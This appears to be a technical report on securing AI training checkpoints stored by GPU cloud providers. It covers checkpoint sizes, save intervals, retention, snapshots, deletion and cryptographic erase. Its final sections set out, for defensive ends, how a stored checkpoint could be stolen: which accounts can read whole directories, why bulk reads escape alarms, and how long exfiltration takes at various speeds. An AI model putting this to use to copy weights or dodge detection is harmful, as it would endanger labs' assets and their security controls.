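# Security of AI Training Checkpoints on Storage Run by GPU Cloud Providers

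## What is a training checkpoint, and who runs the storage that holds it?

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of an AI training run, from which the run can later continue. Labs, the companies that train large models, save checkpoints repeatedly over runs that can last for months. Many labs rent the computers they train on. The owner may be a general cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a neocloud, a newer kind of company that specialises in renting out GPUs, the processors that do the training. The company that operates the rented computers, the provider, often operates the storage as well. A lab's checkpoints, its most valuable asset, can therefore sit on drives that another company's staff maintain, and they stay there when the training run is idle or over. Anyone who obtains a complete checkpoint can run the model, so the security of these copies matters.

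### What a checkpoint contains

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts a little at every step. The optimizer, the algorithm that makes these adjustments, keeps several extra numbers for each weight, usually running averages of recent corrections, and uses them to work out the next adjustment. These extra numbers are the optimizer state. The finished model can run without them, but a training run that restarts without them does not pick up where it stopped. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of training at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, also lists two smaller parts of a checkpoint: a record of how far the run has got through its training data, and miscellaneous metadata.

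The weights take up only a small share of a checkpoint. Ramakalanjiyam and Kaynar (2024), in *AI Storage*, a talk for the storage industry association SNIA, allow 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself and 12 for the optimizer state and everything else. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, measured a 42-gigabyte checkpoint for a model with 3 billion weights, which is also 14 bytes per weight. A copy that can only run the model would therefore need about a seventh of the space of one that can resume training, though the ratio depends on the number formats a lab chooses.

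Labs save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. The GPUs in a large run work in lockstep, so one fault can stop the whole job. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs (cited in Lablup, 2026, *From Detection to Recovery*). After each interruption, the run reloads a checkpoint and repeats only the work done since it was saved.

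A model can also get worse during training at tasks it used to handle, even when no hardware has failed. Engineers then go back to a checkpoint saved before the problem began, which may not be the newest one. To catch such problems, ByteDance loads recent checkpoints onto separate computers and tests them while training continues. Over 30 days, Chen and colleagues counted 3,589 of these evaluations, which found 156 serious regressions. The evaluation computers are often in a different data centre from the training cluster, so the checkpoint data has to be sent between them. Later training stages, such as fine-tuning a general model for particular tasks, also start from a checkpoint. A lab may also save one to pause a run and free the GPUs for something more urgent.

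### One save, step by step

Writing terabytes to distant storage is slow and idle GPUs are expensive, so large runs save checkpoints in stages, each slower and more durable than the one before. Lockwood, who was then working on very large training clusters at Microsoft, gives rough times for a 500-gigabyte checkpoint in *LLM training without a parallel file system* (2025). The first three stages below follow that account.

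1. Software copies the state from GPU memory into host memory, the ordinary working memory of the server that houses the GPUs. This takes about a second, and then training continues. If the server crashes, the copy is gone.
2. The server sends the copy across the cluster's internal network to a solid-state drive in a neighbouring server, in about ten seconds. The run can now survive the loss of a machine.
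3. A background process copies the checkpoint from that drive to shared storage outside the GPU servers, in a minute or two. This copy survives the loss of the whole cluster. The shared storage may be a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. It may also be an object store, which holds named items behind a web-style interface with access rules.
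4. A checkpoint that lands first on a file system may move on to an object store. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, recommends its shared file system for checkpoints during a run within one cluster, and its object store for models that many jobs will read, because customers can reach the object store from any region.
5. Backups and archives come last. Some storage systems take snapshots, which preserve the contents of a volume at a given moment, without anyone asking for them. Google Cloud, in its storage guidance for machine learning, treats archiving as a normal stage in which the customer keeps the model for a long time.

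Few training runs need every layer of storage. The Microsoft clusters that Lockwood describes copy checkpoints from local drives straight to an object store, with no parallel file system. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping small records of recent changes in the GPU servers' memory and sending only full checkpoints to remote storage. Although this design aims to rely less on remote storage, it still puts a complete copy of the model there.

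A checkpoint usually reaches storage as many files. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the training software divides it into shards, and each GPU writes its own. According to Gossman and colleagues, DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, produces hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint; their 3-billion-weight model produced 132 on only four GPUs. Large runs also train several identical replicas of the model in parallel to process more data, but only one replica needs saving, so a checkpoint from a run on thousands of servers is no larger than one of the same model from a run on three.

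Each file, or shard, of a split checkpoint holds only part of the model, but the full set holds all of it, along with metadata that records where each piece goes. Reassembling the pieces is routine. ByteDance's evaluation software, for example, collects the shards, drops the optimizer state and writes the weights in a standard format for running models. Splitting a checkpoint makes it faster to save but gives little protection against someone who can read the entire directory.

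### The storage systems

Lustre, the classic parallel file system, has long been used in scientific supercomputing. One set of its servers stores file names and locations, and another stores the contents. VAST Data and WEKA sell newer systems for the same job. Both also offer an object interface, so a lab can save a checkpoint as a file and another program can fetch the same data as an object. A review of who can read a checkpoint on such a system has to cover both file and object access.

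The research firm SemiAnalysis found that most GPU cloud customers ask for storage that someone else runs, whether a file system (such as WEKA, Lustre, VAST or DDN), an object store, or both, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. Some set up their own file server instead and tend to have trouble with large numbers of small files.

CoreWeave is the best documented of the large neoclouds. Its shared file system runs on VAST, and SiliconANGLE (2025) called VAST's software a critical component of CoreWeave's data centres. CoreWeave also sells its own object store, which caches recently used data on the GPU servers' drives. VAST's co-founder Jeff Denworth has said that the four "neocloud giants" in SemiAnalysis's ranking all standardised on VAST, but this is a vendor's claim about its own sales. A provider may use more than one supplier. Megaport,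 a smaller neocloud, stores objects with both VAST and the storage company Wasabi, according to Blocks and Files' *Wasabi helps out VAST Data-using Megaport neocloud* (2026).

### Who runs what

When a lab trains a model on a GPU cloud, the lab supplies the training code and data, starts the job and decides when to save checkpoints. The provider runs the building, the servers and the network. It may also run the storage software, the drives and the service that holds the encryption keys.

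Renting bare metal, meaning whole physical servers with no provider software layer between the tenant and the hardware, does not give a lab control over the storage, which is a different set of machines. CoreWeave rents bare metal, but *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for SemiAnalysis, describes a separate processor in every server, controlled by CoreWeave, that handles network isolation and the path to storage.

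Companies other than the lab and the provider can also be involved. Lablup, a Korean software company, describes the training of the 102-billion-weight Solar Open model on 504 GPUs, with checkpoints going to a VAST system over a dedicated storage network. Five organisations shared the monitoring data: Lablup, the telecoms company SKT, the model developer Upstage, Nvidia's Korean arm and VAST. Sharing it helped them trace a storage bottleneck that appeared only at around 60 servers and that none of them could have isolated alone.

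Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the drives | Who runs the storage software | Other tenants on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared provider-run storage | Provider | Provider and its storage vendor | Yes | CoreWeave Distributed File Storage |
| Dedicated provider-run storage | Provider | Provider and vendor set it up; the lab manages users and settings | No | CoreWeave Dedicated VAST Storage |
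| Lab-run storage on rented hardware | Provider | Lab | No | A file server, or WEKA software, that a lab installs on rented servers |
| Lab-owned storage | Lab | Lab | No | ByteDance's in-house storage comes closest |

In the shared arrangement, only software separates one customer's files from another's. CoreWeave describes its Distributed File Storage as a "shared, multi-tenant filesystem" and warns that other tenants' activity can slow it down. CoreWeave says its dedicated product gives one customer all the storage hardware, with up to 100 petabytes of space, in the same data centre as the customer's GPUs. The provider still has physical control of the machines. Writing for VAST in *The Real Matrix*, Prickett (2025) reports that CoreWeave sets up dedicated clusters for its largest tenants, while newcomers trying out about a hundred GPUs use shared ones. If that still holds, a frontier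 lab at CoreWeave is more likely to use dedicated storage than shared storage.

That is an inference, because labs disclose little about where they store frontier checkpoints. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave are public, and Nanos and colleagues put the 2025 commitments, which are aimed at training, at $22.4 billion. The public record does not show which storage system receives the checkpoints from those machines, or whether OpenAI or CoreWeave administers it. ByteDance's paper is a rare case of a large developer describing its own checkpoint storage in detail. Lockwood later moved to VAST, and *LLM training in practice* (Lockwood, 2025) analysed 85,000 checkpoints using operating data from VAST systems in production. That is good evidence that large runs save to VAST, but the total does not show where any particular lab stores its checkpoints.

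### Encryption states and security levels

Encryption at rest protects data stored on a drive, so a stolen drive can't be read without the key. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. A provider can offer one without the other. CoreWeave's shared file system, for example, encrypts all data at rest by default, but CoreWeave does not support encrypting data as it moves between a customer's jobs and that storage.

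Encryption in use protects data while a processor works on it, when the data would ordinarily have to be unencrypted. The usual method is confidential computing, in which hardware isolates and encrypts a program's memory and is designed to stop the machine's operator from reading it. Storage companies have started to sell this too. VAST Data (2026) introduced DataEnclave, arguing that model developers are often unwilling to put their weights where another organisation's administrators could inspect them.

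RAND, a US research institute, publishes the scale commonly used to judge how much protection is enough. The lowest level, SL1, should stop amateurs. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the highest level, SL5, should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority.

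## How many copies does a training run leave, and how long do they last?

A large run can save its state thousands of times, and every complete save contains the whole model. Training software can delete older saves as it goes, so only a few may exist at any one time. How many remain at the end depends on the lab's settings, on features of the storage that the lab may not have chosen, and on how the provider disposes of drives. Engineers have published good measurements of how often runs save, but much less about when the last copy of a checkpoint disappears.

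### The size of one checkpoint

Two of the 14 bytes per weight mentioned earlier hold the 16-bit weight that the GPUs compute with. The other 12 hold three 32-bit numbers used by the optimizer, typically Adam or a close relative: a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages called moments, one of recent corrections and one of their squares.

For a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, this gives:

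- 16-bit weights: 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB
- 32-bit weights and two moments: 405 billion × 12 bytes = 4.86 TB
- full checkpoint: 5.67 TB

Measured checkpoint sizes are close to the rule. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer state for a model with 7 billion weights, and 25 GB and 148 GB for one with 13 billion. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that each save of the 102-billion-weight model in the 504-GPU Solar Open run wrote about 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per weight.

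The 12 bytes of optimizer state per parameter include a full copy of the weights, in higher precision than the 16-bit copy the GPUs compute with. If a lab deletes the 16-bit weight files but keeps the optimizer files, the model can still be recovered from them.

### How often a run saves

Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely wastes work when something breaks. Engineers usually settle the trade-off with a formula that John Young published in 1974 and John Daly later refined. Let δ be the time that one save holds up training, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves. Saving costs a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, so lost work costs about T/2M. The sum of the two is smallest when

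T = √(2δM)

and at that interval the two costs are equal.

Llama 3 is the best-known case to apply the formula to, though it is now an old one. The 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mentioned earlier, give a mean of 3.1 hours between failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the training, also lists 47 planned interruptions, and including them gives 2.8 hours, the figure Maurya and colleagues give. If each save held up training for 30 seconds, an assumption made here for illustration, the formula would give an interval of about 14 minutes between saves. Over 54 days that comes to about 5,700 saves, or 32 petabytes if Meta had kept every one. Meta's storage for the run offered 240 petabytes, so capacity alone would not have forced it to delete any.

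Because the formula takes a square root, the interval changes proportionally less than its inputs. A five-second pause would give an interval of under six minutes and a total of about 14,000 saves; a two-minute pause would give 27 minutes and about 2,900 saves. Only the time that training stands still counts towards δ, so the staged saves described earlier shorten the interval. Larger clusters also shorten it, because they fail more often. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure roughly every 30 minutes. With a 30-second pause, the formula would then give an interval of five or six minutes.

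Engineers report longer intervals between saves than the formula gives. Lablup followed the Solar Open run for 55 days and counted 523 saves indirectly, from bursts of more than 20 GB per second in the traffic to storage. It estimated how long each save paused training from the number of 30-second samples the burst covered. Training ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, so Lablup estimated the mean time between failures at 56.2 hours. The run had three phases, in which the model trained on increasingly long stretches of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

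| Solar Open phase | Saves counted | Pause per save | Interval by formula | Median interval measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000-token texts | 466 | 18 s | 45 min | 134 min |
| 32,000-token texts | 36 | 32 s | 60 min | 199 min |
| 100,000-token texts | 21 | 30 s | 58 min | 82 min |

In the first and longest phase, the operators saved checkpoints at a third of the formula's ideal rate. Lablup estimates that saves and lost work together took up 2.2% of training time in that phase. The same inputs give about 1.3% at the ideal interval, so the longer interval added less than one percentage point. Because this total changes little near the ideal interval, a lab that wants fewer checkpoints in storage can save less often and lose little training time.

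The Swiss model Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, is a second example. The Swiss AI Initiative's researchers trained it on machines and storage run by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, an arrangement similar to that between a lab and a provider. *Apertus*, the model's technical report, describes saving a checkpoint every 250 training steps, an interval chosen with the Young/Daly formula (*Apertus* (2025)). At the throughput and batch size reported for 4,096 GPUs, 250 steps take about 24 minutes. If the batch size had stayed the same throughout, training on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 890,000 steps and left some 3,600 checkpoints, or 3.5 petabytes at 14 bytes per weight.

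The inputs given for Apertus do not quite fit its interval. The team says that each save delayed training by a few seconds and that failures were a few hours apart, but five seconds and three hours would give an interval of five or six minutes. Part of the explanation may be that "a few seconds" omits the slight slowdown in training during background writes, which Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. Jobs also ran under a scheduler time limit, eventually extended to 48 hours, and each wrote an additional, final checkpoint shortly before its time ran out.

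### How many saves survive

Common training frameworks can keep a rolling window of recent saves and delete the rest. *RetainZ* (Chu and Yang, 2026) describes how this works in Megatron and TorchTitan. If the window holds three saves, the software may delete save 17 only once save 20 is safely in storage, because a crash while writing save 20 would otherwise leave the run with one fewer complete save to fall back on. Four checkpoints can therefore exist for a short time. At the 14-minute interval worked out for Llama 3, software that kept three saves would delete almost all of the 5,700 about 40 minutes after writing them.

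Most saves should end that way on a run with a strict window, but the Solar Open measurements show that a run can work differently. That run made 523 saves of 1,295 GB each, or 677 TB in total. Over the same 55 days, storage use grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, and Lablup names accumulating checkpoint files as the main cause. If checkpoints made up all of the growth, about three quarters of them, close to 400 complete copies, were still there at the end. The true number could be lower if other files account for some of the growth, or higher if the operators deleted older data in the meantime.

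The operators were under no pressure to delete checkpoints, because the storage system was 43% full at the end of the period and would have taken more than four more months to fill at the same rate. Solar Open is also an open-weight model, so its developers had less reason to worry about stray copies than a lab that keeps its weights secret. Still, its training run is the only one with detailed public figures on both saves and storage growth, and those figures do not support the common assumption that old checkpoints get overwritten.

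Price is also a weak incentive to delete checkpoints. Nanos and colleagues quote a list price of $0.11 per gigabyte per month for active data at CoreWeave. At that rate, a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-weight model costs about $620 a month to keep, and the 16-bit weights alone cost about $90. Keeping all 5,700 hypothetical saves would cost $3.6 million a month, enough to make a company delete old ones on a rolling basis. But a few dozen forgotten checkpoints would not stand out on the bill of a company spending billions on GPUs.

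### Checkpoints that labs keep on purpose

Alongside the rolling window, labs mark some saves as milestones and exempt them from deletion. Labs can use a milestone to go back to a state from before a problem began. Maurya and colleagues give the example of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error that are hard to predict. Researchers also compare milestones to study how a model changed, or merge several into one model. Meta made the final pretrained Llama 3 405B by averaging checkpoints from the last part of pretraining, so it had to keep those checkpoints at least until it had computed the average.

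Open research projects keep the most checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) describes the Pythia series, a family of small language models released for the study of training, as including 154 checkpoints for each run. Across seven model sizes, that makes more than a thousand checkpoints. The published file for one of them, from a model with a billion weights, is faulty, and researchers have to work around it. A commercial lab has no reason to publish such a collection, but its researchers might well want one for their own use.

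Later training stages leave more checkpoints. Llama 3's developers took a pretrained checkpoint through several rounds of fine-tuning, and also used one as the starting point for a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers. With Apertus 1.5, the successor to the Swiss model, the team finished a stage of training on long texts, tested the resulting checkpoints and continued with the best, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). It then ran two versions of the next stage, reinforcement learning, side by side and used only one for the released models. Each such choice leaves rejected checkpoints that are nearly as capable as the chosen one but easy to forget, because nobody needs them again.

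Anthropic has promised to keep some milestones. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as it exists. Anthropic's reasons include the models' possible welfare and the wish to make past models available again one day. The promise covers only weights, which are a seventh of the size of full checkpoints. A lab could meet it with a small number of offline copies, without keeping intermediate saves or optimizer state.

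Litigation can also stop deletion. A company that expects a lawsuit in the United States must preserve relevant evidence, and the instruction to suspend routine deletion is called a legal hold. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations, but a dispute over what a model learned from its training data could plausibly lead to a hold on checkpoints too, which would last as long as the case. A lab can limit the exposure by moving held checkpoints to separate storage, encrypted with a separate key, as soon as the hold begins.

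### Tiered and partial checkpoints

Two lines of research reduce the amount of data that reaches shared storage. Tiered designs do so by using data held in memory to recover from common failures. TierCheck keeps each server's records of recent changes in its own memory and a neighbour's, so full checkpoints can go to remote storage much less often. Han and colleagues chose neighbours in the same rack, which makes copying fast but means that a power failure in the rack destroys both copies. The run needs the remote checkpoint only when both copies are lost. The software deletes old records from memory once every part of the cluster has saved its next full checkpoint to remote storage.

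If failures big enough to destroy both memory copies occurred once every 30 days, and a full save still took 30 seconds, the ideal interval between remote saves under Young's formula would be about three and a half hours. A 54-day run would then send about 370 full checkpoints to shared storage instead of 5,700. Han and colleagues tested the design on 16 GPUs, with models of up to 40 billion weights, so it is still unclear how it would behave on a frontier run. The design leaves fewer files on storage but keeps more of the model's state in the memory of rented servers, where it is lost when the power goes off.

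Partial designs save only the parts of the model that have changed. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *LayerCheck* that a model's layers, the blocks of weights that data passes through in turn, change at different speeds during post-training (the stages after the initial, longest phase of training). Their software adds up how much each layer has changed since it was last saved. It saves the layer and its optimizer state when the total passes a threshold, which for most layers is about a thousandth of the size of the weights. It saves most layers about every 200 steps, and any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without being saved is saved regardless of its total.

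After a failure, the software combines the newest saved version of each layer into one model. Although these versions date from different moments, the model's error after a restart stayed within 0.54% of that in an uninterrupted run. The total volume of checkpoint data fell by a factor of up to 22.6. *LLMTailor* (2026), an earlier tool that assembles a checkpoint from parts of several others, reduced the total 4.3-fold for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

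Partial checkpoints take up less space, but this improves security less than it seems to, because the storage still holds a complete, working model at every moment. They also make cleanup harder. Deleting all but the newest three saves is safe with ordinary checkpoints, but with partial ones, the only current version of a layer that changes slowly may be in an old file. The software therefore has to track each layer separately before it can delete anything, and if it is set to delete conservatively, old files remain in storage.

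### Copies outside the checkpoint directory

A lab that lists the contents of its checkpoint directory will miss many copies, including some in the GPU servers' memory. When training began on the Solar Open run, the software set aside a buffer in each server's memory, about 48 GB on most servers, and passed every save through it on the way to storage. Because every save uses the same buffer, a server's piece of the latest save can stay there until the next one replaces it. Operating systems also keep recently read files in spare memory in case a program needs to read them again. Lablup found signs that data had stayed in memory after the job that loaded it had ended, and that restarted sessions had reused it.

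Other copies are on the GPU servers' own drives. CoreWeave's object-store cache extends over every GPU server in a cluster, and it will hold a copy of any model that many jobs load. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave boots a server over the network to a clean state before another tenant can use it. But booting a fresh operating system doesn't necessarily erase the drives, so a lab should ask the provider to confirm that it does both.

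Storage snapshots can preserve checkpoints that a training job has deleted from its rolling window. A snapshot stops the storage system from reusing the space when someone later deletes or changes a file, rather than copying the data upfront. If a run keeps three checkpoints at a time on a volume with daily snapshots that last 30 days, the checkpoint directory shows three checkpoints, but the snapshots preserve up to 90 more, which would occupy about 510 TB at Llama 3's size. Anyone with the right to browse or restore snapshots can still read these checkpoints, even though the training job deleted them correctly.

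Object stores have a similar feature called versioning. When it is on, deleting an object in Amazon's S3 only adds a marker that hides it, and the earlier version stays until someone or a scheduled rule deletes that specific version. S3 can also replicate objects to a second region. If an administrator permanently deletes a version in the first region, Amazon does not repeat the deletion in the second, so that an intruder cannot destroy both copies at once. A lab therefore has to delete old versions in each region separately.

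Storage systems also store data redundantly to survive broken drives. Some keep two or three whole copies. Others use erasure coding, which splits data into fragments and adds extra ones, so the system can rebuild a file even if several are missing. Deleting a file normally removes this redundant data too. Backups are meant to survive a deletion, and they often sit in a different system with its own administrators.

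Testing produces copies that contain only the weights and are ready to run, which is the most convenient format for misuse. ByteDance runs about 120 evaluations a day, as described earlier, many of them in other data centres. Once tests are complete and training looks healthy, ByteDance's checkpoint software, ByteCheckpoint, moves the original files from solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). The exported weights need their own deletion rule, because a rule that covers only the training directory will not delete them.

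Failed drives can also carry checkpoint data out of the building. Faulty solid-state drives in the GPU servers caused three of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training, and drives fail routinely in large storage systems. If 1% of drives fail in a year, for example, a system with 10,000 drives has about 100 failures annually. Manufacturers commonly want a failed drive back before they replace it under warranty, and software cannot wipe a drive that no longer responds to commands. Several hardware makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives, and Amazon's published policy is to keep media that held customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. One drive from a large storage system usually holds only scattered fragments of a checkpoint, but a local drive in a GPU server may hold a whole shard.

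### What happens when a lab deletes a checkpoint

Deleting a file removes the reference to it but leaves the contents on the drive for a time. On solid-state drives, the delay occurs because the drive can write data in small units, called pages, but can erase only much larger blocks. When a block contains both deleted and current data, the drive has to copy the current data elsewhere before erasing the block. The drive's controller schedules this work, and the lab can't observe it.

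On zoned drives, a newer type, software on the server does this work, so the delay can be measured. The software fills each zone from start to finish and must reset the whole zone before reusing any of it. If a short-lived save shares a zone with a milestone, the short-lived save's data stays on the drive after deletion until the software moves the milestone elsewhere.

Chu and Yang built RetainZ to avoid this. When a checkpoint arrives, RetainZ reads the framework's retention rule, works out when the checkpoint will be due for deletion, and groups it with others that have similar deadlines. Milestones go in separate zones. They tested it on an emulated drive with 64 zones at 84% load. Deleted data took up the equivalent of 3.7 zones on average, or nearly 6% of the drive, with an established file-placement method, compared with 1.1 zones with RetainZ. The aim was speed and the emulated drive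 was tiny, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to a production system. The experiment shows that deleted checkpoint data lingers, and that the amount depends on placement software few labs will have examined.

Reading these remains requires access to the drive itself or to the software that manages it, and an account on the file system is not enough. In practice, this limits it to the provider's staff, a supplier, or someone who has obtained the drive.

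Cloud providers wait before erasing deleted data in case the customer deleted it by accident. The periods below come from the providers' general terms and documentation as they stood in 2025.

| Event | How long the data or key can remain |
|---|---|
| Deleting an object in Google Cloud Storage | Recoverable for 7 days by default |
| Deleting customer data from Google Cloud | Up to 180 days until all copies are gone, backups included |
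| Ending a Microsoft cloud subscription | 90 days in which the customer can retrieve the data, then up to 90 more for deletion |
| Scheduling an encryption key for deletion at Amazon | 7 to 30 days, as the customer chooses |
| Deleting a key in Microsoft's Azure Key Vault | Recoverable for 7 to 90 days |

These are upper limits for standard services at the largest clouds, and providers probably delete most data sooner. A neocloud's deadline depends on its contract with the lab, which may set a stricter limit or none at all. When a contract ends, the lab can lose its administrative access months before the provider's last backup expires, so it is safer for the lab to delete its checkpoints, destroy the keys and check the result while it still has access.

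Write-once storage prevents early deletion. In the stricter mode of Amazon's Object Lock, for instance, even the account's owner can't delete a locked object before its retention date without closing the whole account. This protects a lab's work from an intruder or an angry employee who wants to destroy it, but it also means that the lab can't easily remove a checkpoint it locked for seven years by mistake. Write-once storage suits a few chosen milestones, stored in encrypted form, but is poorly suited to a rolling window of recent checkpoints.

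### Wiping drives and destroying keys

The standard reference for getting rid of stored data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known as Special Publication 800-88. Revision 2 appeared in 2025. NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort, and distinguishes three degrees of it:

- Clear: ordinary commands, such as overwriting, remove the data from every location that a user can address. This defeats simple recovery tools.
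- Purge: stronger methods put the data out of reach of a well-equipped laboratory, while the drive may remain usable.
- Destroy: the data is equally unrecoverable and the drive can never store anything again, for example because someone has shredded or melted it.

Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives than on older magnetic disks. Solid-state drives contain spare capacity that users cannot address, and the controller may write the new data elsewhere and leave the old data in place. Clearing such a drive is not enough to protect weights that a state might want to steal.

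A tenant on shared storage can't order any of these for a particular drive, because the same drive holds other customers' data. Even on dedicated storage, purging hundreds of drives to remove one checkpoint would be impractical. Cryptographic erase avoids both problems. If everything on the drives is encrypted, destroying every copy of the key makes the data unreadable wherever it is stored, including in snapshots, replicas, write-once backups and failed drives that no longer accept commands. NIST accepts cryptographic erase as a way to purge data, and on provider-run storage it is often the only purge method a lab can start by itself.

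Erasing data by destroying its encryption key works only under three conditions. The data must have been encrypted before it first reached the drive, because switching encryption on later leaves earlier, readable traces. The encryption must be strong enough to protect the weights for as long as they matter. And whoever erases the data must be able to find and destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups, in escrow or held by a key-management service. Many systems encrypt the data with one key and then encrypt that key with a second, called a wrapping key. In those systems, destroying the wrapping key is enough if no unwrapped copy of the first key survives.

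Running machines often hold such a copy. Amazon warns that disabling or deleting a key does not immediately affect a disk volume already attached to a server, because the hardware keeps the unwrapped key in memory while the volume is attached. Until the waiting periods in the table run out, someone with sufficient rights can also cancel the deletion and restore the key.

If one key covers a whole file system, destroying the key erases the milestones along with the unwanted checkpoints, so nobody will destroy it while the lab still needs anything on that system. To use cryptographic erase during a run, a lab needs separate keys at least for rolling saves, milestones and evaluation exports, and preferably a new key for each milestone. Destroying a key does not erase copies stored without that encryption, such as weights an engineer exported to an unencrypted scratch disk for a quick test.

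A lab can verify part of a deletion by listing its remaining snapshots and object versions, trying to read a checkpoint after its key is deleted, and inspecting the key service's logs. It cannot directly confirm that a provider has destroyed every backup of a key or shredded a particular drive. NIST recommends a certificate for each drive, recording the serial number, the method and the person responsible, and a lab can require one in its contract. How far a lab can rely on the provider's assurance about a key depends on who controlled the key.

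## Why might a stored checkpoint be easier to steal than the weights in a running cluster?

A stored checkpoint may be easier to steal than the same weights in a running cluster because its files outlast the job, their formats are documented, more accounts and machines can read them, and large reads are too routine to raise suspicion. This argument rests on how the systems work rather than on past thefts, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) states that a lab's security can be comprehensive everywhere else and still fail if a less secure copy of the weights exists.

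### Stored and live weights compared

Weights in GPU memory change at every training step and disappear when the power goes off, while a stored checkpoint stays the same for months or years. An intruder who gets in after a run has ended may find no weights in GPU memory but a complete model in storage.

While a model is in training, storage holds the only lasting copies of its weights, but the difference in risk between storage and running machines is smaller once the model is serving users. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, points out that live weights are transient during training but stay in memory for long periods once a model is in service, often on another company's hardware. Someone with access to that hardware could reconstruct the weights, so the serving machines may be as exposed as the checkpoints.

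Constant change protects live weights less than one might expect. The LayerCheck experiments showed that a copy can be useful even if its parts were captured at different moments.

The weakest of the four arguments is that checkpoints use documented formats. Public software can load the common ones, which helps an unskilled thief. A skilled thief gains less, because live weights are not well hidden either. *CloakLM* reports that PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used programs for training and running models, place weights in large continuous blocks of memory and read them in a predictable order. A documented format can also be encrypted. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a model file format designed to protect weights from a thief who has the whole file and any analysis tool, but not the keys.

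A bigger difference is the access a thief needs. Reading live weights requires control of the training software, the server it runs on or the hardware itself, whereas an account with permission to open the files is enough to read a checkpoint. Training jobs, evaluation jobs, backup software, researchers and storage administrators may all have such accounts. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected labs to scale this back.

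RAND's benchmark for SL3 would end most direct access to the weights. Even authorised users could not read the weight files, because anyone who can read them can copy them. They would instead use interfaces that run the model or return a limited amount of output, or work on an isolated network. At most 20 people could make copies. RAND concedes that much existing software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights and would not comply. Some of the experts it interviewed said that weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

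Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a less drastic approach, in which an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval to receive temporary permission. This works for people, but automated jobs that load checkpoints many times a day need some other control.

Shared storage also makes a single compromised server more dangerous. Depending on how the training software divides the work, only a small share of the model may pass through one server's memory. In the Solar Open run, most servers wrote about 26 GB of each 1,295 GB save, or 2%. But any server may have to take over from one that has failed, so each normally has permission to read the whole checkpoint directory. An intruder on one server out of 60 may therefore be able to copy the whole model from storage, even if the server's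 memory contains only a fraction of it. A lab could reduce this risk by letting running jobs write checkpoints but not read them, and granting read access only during a restart.

Theft of a stored checkpoint can also be hard to detect, because normal training involves large reads from storage. Whenever the Solar Open run started up, its servers read checkpoints and training data at about 230 GB per second, so an alarm triggered by large reads alone would go off at every restart. A better alarm might look for large reads in the middle of stable training, when the scheduler has no record of a new job. Such a read would have stood out in the Solar Open run. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that storage traffic fell to almost nothing once loading had finished, because the servers kept their training data in memory. This method would be harder to use at ByteDance, where about 120 evaluations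 a day load recent checkpoints while training continues.

Storage does give defenders one advantage, because a lab can put decoys in it. RAND suggests storing a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open and setting an alert in case anyone does, but it adds that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

### How long a copy takes

A thief who can read a checkpoint inside a data centre still has to get the data out, usually over a network. At eight bits to the byte, 810 GB is 6.48 trillion bits, which take 1.8 hours to send at one gigabit per second (1 Gb/s). The table gives times for a model with 405 billion weights, assuming an uninterrupted transfer at full speed.

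| Outbound speed | Full checkpoint (5.67 TB) | 16-bit weights (810 GB) | 4-bit weights (203 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 1.3 hours | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 13 hours | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 5.3 days | 18 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 53 days | 7.5 days | 1.9 days |

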